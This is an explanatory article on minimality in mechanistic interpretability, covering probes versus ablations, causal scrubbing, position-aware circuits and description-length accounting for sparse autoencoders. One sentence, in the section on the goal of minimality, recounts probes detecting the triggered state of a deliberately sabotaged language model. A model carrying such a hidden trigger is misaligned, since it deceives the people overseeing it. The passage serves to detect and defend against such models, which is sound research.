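# Minimal explanations in mechanistic interpretability: describing only what a neural network uses

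## Information a network contains and information it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its main approaches, reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and then test the hypotheses. Minimality is a standard for judging the resulting explanation. A minimal explanation contains the variables and mechanisms the network relies on, and no others. A variable here is any quantity an explanation names, such as "the verb is in the past tense". A mechanism is a part of the computation that does one job, which the network needs on some inputs and not on others.

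A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations.

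A layer that computes 1,000 numbers places each input at a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, with the concept more strongly present the further a point lies along its direction. Researchers call such a direction a feature, although usage varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also counts curved shapes as features, and requires that changing a feature changes the behaviour that goes with the concept.

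According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in a layer's activation space, and they represent more features than the layer has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly, and a single number in the layer is part of the representation of many unrelated features. This would make individual numbers poor variables for an explanation, and it motivates tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

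The basic experiment is ablation. A researcher fully or partly removes a component of the network, or replaces its value with another, then runs the network again and checks whether the output changes.

### Present but unused

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs and is too simple to compute the property on its own, the activations contain information about the property. But only an intervention can establish whether the network's output depends on that information.

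If a layer has two activations, (a, b), and the next layer computes one number, y = 3a + 0·b, then b is present but unused. A probe that copies out the second activation recovers b without error on every input, but changing b never changes y. On an input that produces (2, 5), y is 6, and it stays 6 if b is replaced with 0, with −40, or with its value on some other input. Replacing a with 0 reduces y to 0. This is because y depends only on the activations' component along (1, 0), and b varies along the orthogonal direction (0, 1). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which weights contribute nothing to the output on a given input because the activations have no component along the direction those weights read.

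Activations in a trained network can predict its behavior without causing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode another concept that causes both the refusal and those activations, in which case the predictive layer need not contribute to the refusal.

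A network can also retain information because nothing removed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present in other sentences. For one encoder, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the encoders began. In a companion comparison, starting from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. These results show that a network can carry tense even when tense doesn't help with the training task. But the experiment included no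 intervention, so it cannot rule out that tense had some incidental influence on the answers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) added an intervention by removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the main task.

A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. In vision transformers that count the objects in an image, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping middle-layer activations at the objects' positions for those from another image flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little there. A probe could read the count from some final-layer activations, but swapping those did not change the prediction. Larger networks can also contain information that a probe reads easily but that has little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026)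 reports that in the language model Qwen3 14B, a linear map could often recover which broader concept a term belongs to, but the directions it found only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. In two smaller Llama models, similar directions did fairly well at both recovering the concept and controlling predictions.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A probe could estimate the depth, meaning the number of brackets currently open. On harder versions of the task, its estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Removing the depth direction from the activations did not lower accuracy. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Blocking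 attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys, the vectors an attention head uses to select which position to read, and found that the depth and distance directions took part in that selection. The earlier intervention alone would have suggested that the network contains depth information but doesn't use it.

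### What "uses" means

The word therefore needs a definition with its conditions written in.

1. Choose an output. It may be the network's final answer, a numerical score behind that answer, or its performance on a task.
2. Choose a set of inputs.
3. Choose the permitted interventions: which values may replace the variable, and where in the network.

Given those choices, a network uses a variable if some permitted intervention on it changes the output on at least one of the inputs. In practice, experimenters usually average over inputs and ignore changes below a threshold. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify much the same choices, arguing that words like "mechanism" otherwise refer to different quantities in different papers.

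The small network shows how much each choice matters. Suppose it outputs "yes" when y is above zero and "no" otherwise, and we ablate a, the variable it reads. Mean ablation replaces a's actual value with its average over the chosen inputs, while zero ablation replaces it with 0.

| Output | Values of a | Ablation | Result | Verdict on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1, 2, 3 | Mean | a becomes 2; the answer stays "yes" | Unused |
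| Score y | 1, 2, 3 | Mean | y becomes 6 instead of 3, 6, 9 | Used |
| Answer | −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 | Mean | a becomes 0; three answers turn from "yes" to "no" | Used |
| Answer | 1, 2, 3 | Zero | y becomes 0; three answers turn from "yes" to "no" | Used |

The weights are the same in all four rows. Each row after the first changes one choice, which reverses the verdict. The verdict on b, however, stays the same throughout because b's weight is exactly zero. Such clear cases are rare in trained networks.

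The difference between zero and mean ablation also matters outside toy cases. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of a network may depend on the average. Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what is constant. In the table, a is always positive, a fact that the mean preserves and zero destroys. Which method is right depends on whether the explanation is supposed to account for that fact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several other options, including the value from an altered input and the constant that harms the model's performance least. The choice affects published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested the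 explanation by Wang and colleagues using values from other prompts instead of averages, and found that it agreed less with the full model's outputs, although the difference was statistically clear only when removing whole components, not the connections between them.

An intervention can also hit the wrong variable. Suppose that b happens to equal a on every input in the set. A probe for b may then settle on the prediction (a + b)/2, which is always correct and has the weight vector w = (½, ½). The standard way to erase what a linear probe has found is to subtract the part of the activation h that lies along w:

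h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

For h = (2, 2) this leaves (0, 0), and y drops from 6 to 0. The experiment would wrongly suggest that the network uses b, which it never reads. The opposite error occurs when an ablation changes nothing because a second copy of the information keeps the output correct, as in the two-pathway network of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

Step 3 must also restrict how researchers locate a variable. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of interest. Intervention tests then succeed, but the structure they confirm comes from the mapping. *Parasite Features* (2026) discusses the same result and examines whether passing such a test is enough to make a feature faithful to the network.

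Some philosophers object to making the concept this relative. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 proposal that information counts as a representation only if the system uses it to perform a given task. The objection is that tying the finding to a task makes it less general, and so less able to explain behaviour elsewhere. The loss of generality is real but smaller than it looks, because with the replacement values held fixed, adding outputs or inputs can change a variable from unused to used, but never the reverse. A finding that a variable is unused under broad conditions therefore also holds under any narrower version of them, but a finding made under narrow conditions may not hold under broader ones.

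### The goal of minimality

One explanation of the small network's score is "y is three times a". Another is "the network computes a and b, and y is three times a plus zero times b". Both predict y perfectly, so both are faithful to the network's outputs, but only the first is minimal, because the second includes b, which has no effect on y.

A complete explanation leaves out nothing the network uses, including backup parts that matter only when the main ones fail. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, also ask that each part be simple, meaning that it involves as little computational machinery as possible. Without some such requirement, an explanation could treat the whole network as a single mechanism. It would be minimal, because every input would need exactly one part, but it would tell us nothing about how the network works. Braun and colleagues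 also note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly faithful but so long that it hides whatever structure the network has.

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues mean that the chosen parts perform the task as well as the full model, which is faithfulness to outputs. Braun and colleagues mean that the parts add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues keep that requirement and add one for the internal computation. Any selection of parts that includes the important ones must be enough to produce the output.

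"Minimality" has two senses in this literature. Wang and colleagues apply it to a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Circuit minimality means that the subset has no superfluous members, and the same subset must serve every example of the task. Per-input minimality comes from work that splits a network's weights into parameter components, which are weight vectors that sum to the original weights. It requires that as few components as possible be causally important for the output on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats "active", "used" and "required" as equivalent to "causally important".

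Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Altering the mechanism changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but on all other inputs researchers should be able to delete it without effect. A circuit for answering general questions has to include this mechanism even if only one question in a thousand needs it. Per-input minimality counts the mechanism only on that one question, so a description can include a huge number of mechanisms as long as each input uses few of them.

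Neither sense of minimality is a settled requirement. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating explanations (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), and minimality is not one of them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria, but its final set contains 189 attention heads, and it identifies minimality as the criterion on which its account differs from a sparse circuit.

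One practical reason to leave unused variables out of an explanation is that they add work, because under the scheme of Sharkey and colleagues every part of an explanation needs a description and a test. Some applications can tolerate unused variables. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which simple probes almost perfectly detected the triggered state of a deliberately sabotaged language model. A warning system like this needs the network to contain the information, but not to use it.

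An explanation claims more, and a superfluous variable can make the claim false by implying that the network makes a distinction it does not make. Someone who learns that the small network "computes b" will reasonably expect inputs that differ only in b to give different results, but the activations (2, 5) and (2, 900) both give 6.

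## The same object in different positions: one variable or many?

In the small network y = 3a + 0·b, the superfluous variable, b, had a weight of exactly zero. Deciding what to leave out is harder when a network has many variables that are versions of the same thing. A common example is an object that can appear in different places.

A network might look for a small square in an image divided into an 8 by 8 grid. The image contains at most one square, which fills one cell. An explanation of the network could name one variable, "a square is present", or 64 variables such as "the square is in cell 12", or both. Which choice is minimal depends on how the network works, as four invented networks show.

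### Four networks

Networks A, B and C answer the question "Does the image contain a square?"

- Network A has one detector, a small set of weights that outputs 1 for a cell with a square and 0 for an empty cell. The network applies this detector to all 64 cells and takes the maximum of the results.
- Network B has 64 detectors, one per cell, and training sets the weights of each separately. The network answers "yes" if any detector outputs 1, which is a logical OR.
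- Network C works like A, but also multiplies each cell's value by the cell's number and adds up the results. Its last hidden layer therefore contains both the maximum and the number of the cell with the square. The weight that connects the cell number to the output is zero.
- Network D receives only images with exactly one square, and answers whether the square is in the left half. It applies a shared detector to the 32 cells on the left and takes the maximum.

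The step that combines many values into one, by a maximum or an OR, is known as pooling.

| Network | Variables needed before pooling | Mechanisms that compute them | Variable needed after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 cell values | 1 shared detector | A square is present |
| B | 64 cell values | 64 separate detectors | A square is present |
| C | 64 cell values | 1 shared detector | A square is present |
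| D | 32 cell values | 1 shared detector | The square is in the left half |

Before pooling, network A uses all 64 cell values. If the square is in cell 12, changing that cell's value from 1 to 0 changes the answer to "no". In an empty image, changing any of the 64 values to 1 changes the answer to "yes". But if a researcher replaces all 64 values at once with those from an image whose square is in cell 40, the answer stays "yes", because this moves the square instead of adding or removing one. So every cell value matters, but it makes no difference which cell contains the square. One variable is enough to explain the answer alone, but an explanation of how the network reaches the answer needs all 64 values, because they are the inputs to the maximum.

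Networks A and B give the same answers and need the same variables, but they contain different mechanisms. Deleting A's detector makes the network miss squares everywhere, whereas deleting one of B's detectors makes it miss squares in one cell. An explanation of B that merged the 64 detectors into one would predict the wrong result for this deletion. It would also hide differences between them. If squares rarely appeared in one corner during training, the detector for that corner may be less reliable than the rest. It is fine to describe the detectors together ("each responds to a square in its own cell") as long as the explanation counts 64 mechanisms and lists the exceptions. When there is a square, the answer depends on only one of the 64, so B has many mechanisms in total but needs few on each input. (An image with two squares, either of which is enough for a "yes", would complicate this.)

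Network C's last hidden layer contains the cell number, but the network doesn't use it, so a minimal explanation leaves out both the number and the weighted sum that computes it. The explanation keeps the 64 cell values because the network also computes the maximum from them. A variable can therefore be unnecessary at a late layer even though the network needs the earlier values it was computed from.

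Network D uses one bit of information about the square's position, while specifying the exact cell would take six. Its answer changes only when the square crosses the middle of the image. The task alone does not determine which variables belong in the explanation. Another network could check the 32 cells on the right and answer "left" if it finds nothing there. It would always agree with D, but its explanation would contain a different set of 32 cells from D's.

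### Copies of a detector in image networks

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image, like network A, while a fully connected network has separate weights for each position. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first layer of a fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge-like filters again and again in different places, as in network B. Weight sharing makes interpretation much easier, since researchers can study one neuron per feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies.

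Convolution shares weights across positions only, so networks still learn other kinds of copies. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, and found families of neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles, sizes or colours. One family consists of ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. Rotating the image shifts the activity from one curve detector to another. This property is called equivariance. If f gives the activations for an image x, and g is a transformation such as a rotation, then f is equivariant when

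f(gx) = g f(x),

where g on the right-hand side rearranges the activations. If the activations don't change at all, so that f(gx) = f(x), they are invariant.

Later layers often turn equivariant features into invariant ones. In InceptionV1, a detector for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing dog heads both feed into a detector that responds to either. As in network B, an explanation needs both versions before this step. The combined detector's output no longer depends on which way the dog faces. Olah and colleagues compare a family of such versions to a function that a compiler has copied into many places in a program, which a reader needs to understand only once. They also warn that a copy may have slightly different connections or an exception of its own, which the shared description would miss.

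They found these families by inspecting neurons one at a time. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It encodes an image's activations as a small number of active latents, which are entries in a learned dictionary. It then uses these latents to predict the activations for 32 versions of the image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Each latent therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one per version. Rotating the image corresponds to shifting the blocks, so two latents belong to the same family if rearranging one latent's blocks in some way makes it closely resemble the other.

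On one layer of InceptionV1, the resulting clusters largely matched the families that researchers had proposed earlier. The blocks also showed each latent's symmetry. A line detector's blocks repeat after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down, while a curve detector's blocks repeat only after a full turn. But Gorton compared directions in activation space and did not intervene on the network, so the method can suggest which latents are copies but can't establish that later layers treat them alike.

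The published experiment closest to the 64-cell grid is by Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. Their images contain four of eight possible shapes, arranged in four positions. Rotating an image moves each shape to another position and also turns it. If this changes a network's activations, an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs several directions for one shape, even if the only question is whether the shape is present. Erdogan and Lucic instead trained autoencoders to describe every rotated version of an image in the same way. A separate matrix M then converts the activations for the original image into those for the rotated one:

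ψ(gx) ≈ Mψ(x),

where ψ(x) stands for the network's activations on image x.

In each of the three networks Erdogan and Lucic tested, M accounted for at least 97% of the variance in the transformed activations. This is impressive for the convolutional network, where assuming the activations didn't change accounted for only about 18% under rotation. For a pretrained vision transformer, the same assumption already accounted for 95%, so there was little left to explain. They then trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a shape was present or whether it was in a particular position. On average, probes did best with the new autoencoders, even on the vision transformer, where ordinary autoencoders reproduced the activations more accurately.

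These probe results don't show what the networks use. Turning an image by 180 degrees moves a square from the left half to the right and reverses network D's answer, so latents that are identical for both images cannot explain that answer. The bit D needs would be only in the record of how far the image was turned. A description without position suits network C's last layer, but it omits position information that D uses.

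### Latents for position itself

Position can also be a variable separate from any object. The language model GPT-2 small represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, and adds another learned vector for the token's position in the text. In one sparse autoencoder trained on these sums, only about 50 of the 24,576 latents respond mainly to position. Each responds to a range of neighbouring positions, because the vectors for adjacent positions point in almost the same direction. The autoencoder learns these latents because position accounts for some of the variation in its training data, and it would do so even if no later layer used the position.

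Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, have similar latents. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found latents in early layers that respond to particular rows, columns or patches and together cover the whole image. In deeper layers the patterns become more diffuse.

The same work also estimated which latents contribute to which others. One latent responds to the left side of an object. Latents for precise positions feed into latents for broader regions, and these contribute to the "left side" latent, along with information that the autoencoder failed to capture. This resembles network D because a later variable depends on coarse position, although here "left" is relative to the object, not the image.

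When building circuits, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averages each latent's activation over all the patches in an image. An image has hundreds of patches, many with similar latents, so a circuit that represented each patch separately would be too large for a person to read. For one vision transformer, the averaged circuits scored 94.1% for faithfulness to outputs, measured across a range of circuit sizes. This supports using averaging to explain how the network assigns an image to a class such as "Granny Smith apple", which presumably depends little on where the apple is, but it is weaker support for averaging on a task like D's.

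### One attention head at many positions

An attention head applies the same weights at every position in a text, much as network A applies its detector to every cell. But the head's outputs at different positions are different variables. Many automatic methods for finding circuits don't distinguish between them. These methods give each connection between two components a single score, summed over positions, and include the connection at every position or at none.

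*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that can result from adding up a connection's scores across positions: cancellation and overestimation. A connection's score estimates how much the output would change if the value passing along it came from an altered prompt. In cancellation, positive and negative scores offset each other. A connection that scores +10 at one position and −9 at another has a total of 1, so it ranks below a connection that scores 2 at a single position and 0 elsewhere. In overestimation, many small effects outrank a large one. A connection that scores 1 at each of 12 positions has a total of 12, so it ranks above a connection that scores 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere.

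To measure these errors, they used GPT-2 small and the name task from Wang and colleagues, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They ranked the connections using methods with and without each error and compared the highest-ranked ones. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the data.

| Connections compared | Cancellation: difference between lists | Control | Overestimation: difference between lists | Control |
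|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The errors are well above the noise, but they don't overturn the ranking. More than four fifths of the top connections are the same either way.

Haklay and colleagues instead score each connection separately at each position, along with the routes by which a head carries information between positions. This is simple if all prompts have the same length, but otherwise the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next. They therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They call the list of spans a schema, and found that a language model can write schemas that work about as well as human-written ones.

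They tested the method on three tasks with GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness to the model's outputs at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. In a task where the model continues sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness. A circuit that ignores position has to include each of its connections at every position, even where the connection does nothing. Splitting connections by position gives researchers more parts to choose from, but lets them leave most of those parts out.

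The choice of spans matters for the same reason. In the task about years, one schema put all four digits of the starting year into a single span, while another separated "17" from "41". The single-span schema produced less faithful small circuits but more faithful larger ones. The two pairs of digits have different roles in the task, since only "41" determines which endings are late enough.

Treating a head as one part is harmless if the head does the same job with a similar effect at every position where it operates, or if the explanation is only about its weights. But if the head's effect is concentrated at a few positions, or if it helps at some and hurts at others, treating it as one part hides a difference the network uses. For example, in the bracket-matching transformers of Sharma and colleagues, attention from a closing bracket to its partner mattered far more than a randomly chosen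 connection.

Researchers can also mistake one mechanism for several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which language models copy a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were in the models' training data and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but the connections found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

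To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in six models where the rules relied on different components. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions, but if a search returns different connections for two positions, researchers should likewise test whether one set works in place of the other before they describe two mechanisms.

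### The preference for more specific hypotheses

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing a hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. The hypothesis is a graph of variables, each matched to a part of the network. The researcher replaces each part's activations with its activations on another input that gives the matched variable the same value. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements should not change the network's average performance.

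The 2022 appendix to *Causal scrubbing* measures success by the share of loss recovered, where loss is a measure of error:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs so they have no connection to the correct answers.

For network D, we assume the square is equally likely to be in any cell and define loss as the share of wrong answers. The network makes no errors, and shuffling its outputs raises the loss to 50%. The table shows three hypotheses about the cell values before pooling.

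| Variable in the hypothesis | Where replacement values may come from | Wrong answers | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cell | Images with the square in the same cell | 0% | 100% |
| Left or right half | Images with the square in the same half | 0% | 100% |
| A square is present | Any image | 50% | 0% |

The test rules out the description that is too coarse, but not the one that is too fine. If "left or right half" passes, "the exact cell" must pass too, because the finer description allows only some of the same replacements. So a perfect score does not show that an explanation is minimal.

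We need another reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis, and the appendix contains a possible one. According to the appendix, interpretability researchers prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, although defining this preference is out of scope. For activations that a hypothesis treats as unimportant, the appendix calls one hypothesis more specific than another if it allows strictly more swaps. In network D, this favours "left or right half", which gives less detail than "the exact cell" but allows more swaps. Specificity and minimality therefore favour the same hypothesis here, as they do for network C's last layer, where leaving out the cell number allows researchers to replace it with any value.

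The appendix's other example seems to support the opposite conclusion. It has two hypotheses for the same computation, one with a single node and one with three, and the appendix calls the three-node version more specific. For network B, the equivalent choice is between a single node, "a square is present", and a graph in which 64 nodes, one per detector, feed into that node. The larger graph is still minimal in the sense of leaving out unused variables, because the network uses every detector. It also allows more replacements. With the single node, a researcher can replace all 64 values at once, using the values from another image that contains a square. With the 64 extra nodes, the researcher can replace each cell's value separately, using any image that matches the original in whether that cell contains a square.

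The preferences conflict if minimality means the fewest variables that reproduce the outputs. By that standard, the single node is the better explanation of network B, even though it omits how the network finds the square. The conflict disappears if the explanation must also be faithful to the internal computation, because it then has to include the 64 detectors.

Another conflict remains even with that requirement. Causal scrubbing allows researchers to rewrite a computation in any form that gives the same results, so y = 3a could become y = a + a + a, with three nodes in place of one. The appendix rejects sampling every unimportant node separately, partly because rewriting a model changes which nodes it has. A rule against unused variables would keep all three copies of a, because each affects the output. A preference for more nodes would also favour them, although the original network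 has only one weight there, so ruling them out requires a preference for fewer parts.

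## What an unnecessary variable costs: description length

Preferring explanations with fewer parts requires a way to measure their size, and several researchers have proposed measuring it in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Under the minimum description length principle, from statistics and information theory, the best explanation of some data is the one that lets someone communicate the data in the fewest bits. By this measure, y = a + a + a is a worse explanation than y = 3a because it takes more bits to state and makes the same predictions.

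### A two-part code

Suppose a researcher has recorded what a network did on N inputs and wants to send the record to a colleague. The researcher first sends an explanation, such as a list of variables and the directions that represent them, and then sends the values of those variables for each input:

total length = bits to state the explanation + N × average bits per input

With enough inputs, the second term dominates. Making a description less accurate can shorten it, so a fair comparison considers only explanations whose error stays below a fixed tolerance ε.

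Take the 8 by 8 grid again, but let each image be either empty or contain two squares in different cells. There are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible pairs of cells, so naming the pair takes log₂(2016), or about 11 bits. The variable "a square is present" takes 1 bit per image, and less on average if one answer is more common than the other. (If a tenth of the images contain squares, an efficient code needs 0.47 bits.)

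The explanation must also include a direction in activation space for each variable. In a layer of 768 numbers, one direction takes 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number.

| | The cells of both squares | A square is present |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 64 | 1 |
| Bits to state the directions | 786,432 | 12,288 |
| Bits per image with two squares | About 11 | At most 1 |
| Total for a million such images | 11.8 million | At most 1.0 million |

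For a small set of images, most of the saving comes from stating fewer directions. After about 78,000 images, more of it comes from the bits used to name cells.

The shorter description is an improvement only if it reproduces the output equally well. It does for a network that answers whether the image contains a square. For a network that answers whether the two squares share a row, "a square is present" doesn't tell the colleague the answer. Only 224 of the 2,016 pairs share a row, so a colleague who always guesses "no" is wrong on 11% of the images with squares. An error tolerance of 15% would allow this useless explanation, while a tolerance of 5% would rule it out. The researcher could repair the explanation by sending corrections, which would take about 0.5 bits per image. That is still far less than the 11 bits needed to send the positions, because the output depends only on whether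 the squares share a row.

If the colleague has to reconstruct a layer's activations, the description must include everything that varies in them, whether or not later layers use it. For example, an accurate copy of network C's last layer has to include the cell number. Description length is therefore a reason to leave out unused variables only when researchers measure the error at the output or at whatever later computation they want to explain.

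### Sparse autoencoders, counted in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the two-part code to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*. The explanation consists of the dictionary, sent once, and the active latents with their strengths, sent for each input. The authors let the tolerance apply either to the reconstructed activations or to the network's loss when those activations replace the originals.

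The number of active latents is an unreliable measure of how interpretable an autoencoder's description is, although researchers usually use it as one. A larger dictionary contains closer matches for each activation vector, so it needs fewer latents to reach the same accuracy. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation vector in the data, and exactly one latent is active each time. This description is as sparse as possible, but it is a lookup table and reveals no structure that different inputs share.

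Counting bits puts a price on width. If L₀ latents are active on average, the dictionary has D entries, and each strength takes B bits, then

bits per input ≲ L₀ (B + log₂ D),

where log₂ D is the cost of saying which entry is active. For one layer of GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde and colleagues take a published autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, which comes to 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the dictionary would add one bit for each active latent, so it would pay off only if at least three of the 65 became unnecessary. Minimising L₀ alone would favour the doubling if it saved even one.

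| Description of one token's activations | Active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 13,993 as published |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, looks like a mistake. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and log₂ D is about 1,999. The formula then gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, whereas 13,993 is 7 × 1,999. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

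A better argument against the lookup table is the size of its dictionary, which the comparison leaves out. Ignoring dictionary size is reasonable for the autoencoder, whose 25,000 directions take about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a table with one entry per recorded activation vector grows as fast as the data. Describing it takes 5,376 bits per token, exactly as many as sending the activations without any explanation.

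The comparison also favors the autoencoder because it is less accurate. It accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact. A high percentage like this can hide a large drop in the model's performance. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. One reply gives an example in which a model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the autoencoder and 13 with the whole layer set to zero. By the usual measure, the autoencoder "recovers" about 90% of the loss, even though going from 2 to 3 is a severe decline. A bit count is therefore of little use without an error measure strict enough to detect such damage.

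#### Latents that a reader can understand separately

Compression alone does not make a description readable. A compressed computer file is short, but its bytes make no sense individually. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call independent additivity. If z is a set of latent activations z₁, z₂, ... and e(z) is its explanation, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + ...

The explanation of several active latents should contain nothing beyond the explanations of the individual latents. Otherwise, a reader might have to learn how each latent behaves in the presence of every other. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 312 million pairs, not counting larger groups.

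An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets the condition for reconstruction, because it adds up one vector per active latent. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one latent would then depend on the others. The condition applies only to the description of the activations, so later layers may still combine two latents in a way that neither latent's explanation mentions.

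Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of many widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared settings that reached the same mean squared error, 0.0150, and rounded each active latent's strength to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. They then computed the entropy of each latent's activations, the average number of bits an efficient code would need, and added up the entropies.

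Narrow autoencoders with many active latents had long descriptions because they had to specify the strength of each one, and their latents resembled small fragments of digits. Very wide autoencoders had few active latents but needed many bits to specify which ones were active, and their latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be used in several digits. The experiment supports bit counting as a way to find reusable parts, but it cannot establish that any network uses those parts, because the data were images rather than the activations of a network trained on a task.

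#### When a combination deserves its own latent

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, and the sparsest dictionary may not give the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two yes-or-no properties, A and B. An autoencoder can have one latent for each property and activate both when both are present, or it can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, but the three-latent version is always sparser because at most one latent is active at a time.

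The table shows this calculation for two cases in which A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. The bit counts are sums of the latents' entropies.

| How often A and B occur together | Latents | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
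| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Sparsity favours three latents whether properties A and B are independent or usually occur together. Description length favours two when they are independent and three when they usually occur together. That rule is more sensible, but it depends on how often A and B coincide in the data, not on what the network does with them. If later layers respond to A and B separately and never to the combination, an explanation of those layers needs only two variables, even if a code with three is shorter.

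Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest arranging latents in trees. All birds are animals, so a sender can first say whether "animal" is active, and mention "bird" only if it is. Suppose 20% of inputs involve an animal and half of those animals are birds. The tree needs 0.922 bits per input, while separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" need 0.938. The saving is small, but a sparsity penalty would favor the separate latents, because the tree activates two latents for every bird instead of one.

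### Wiring, components and human concepts

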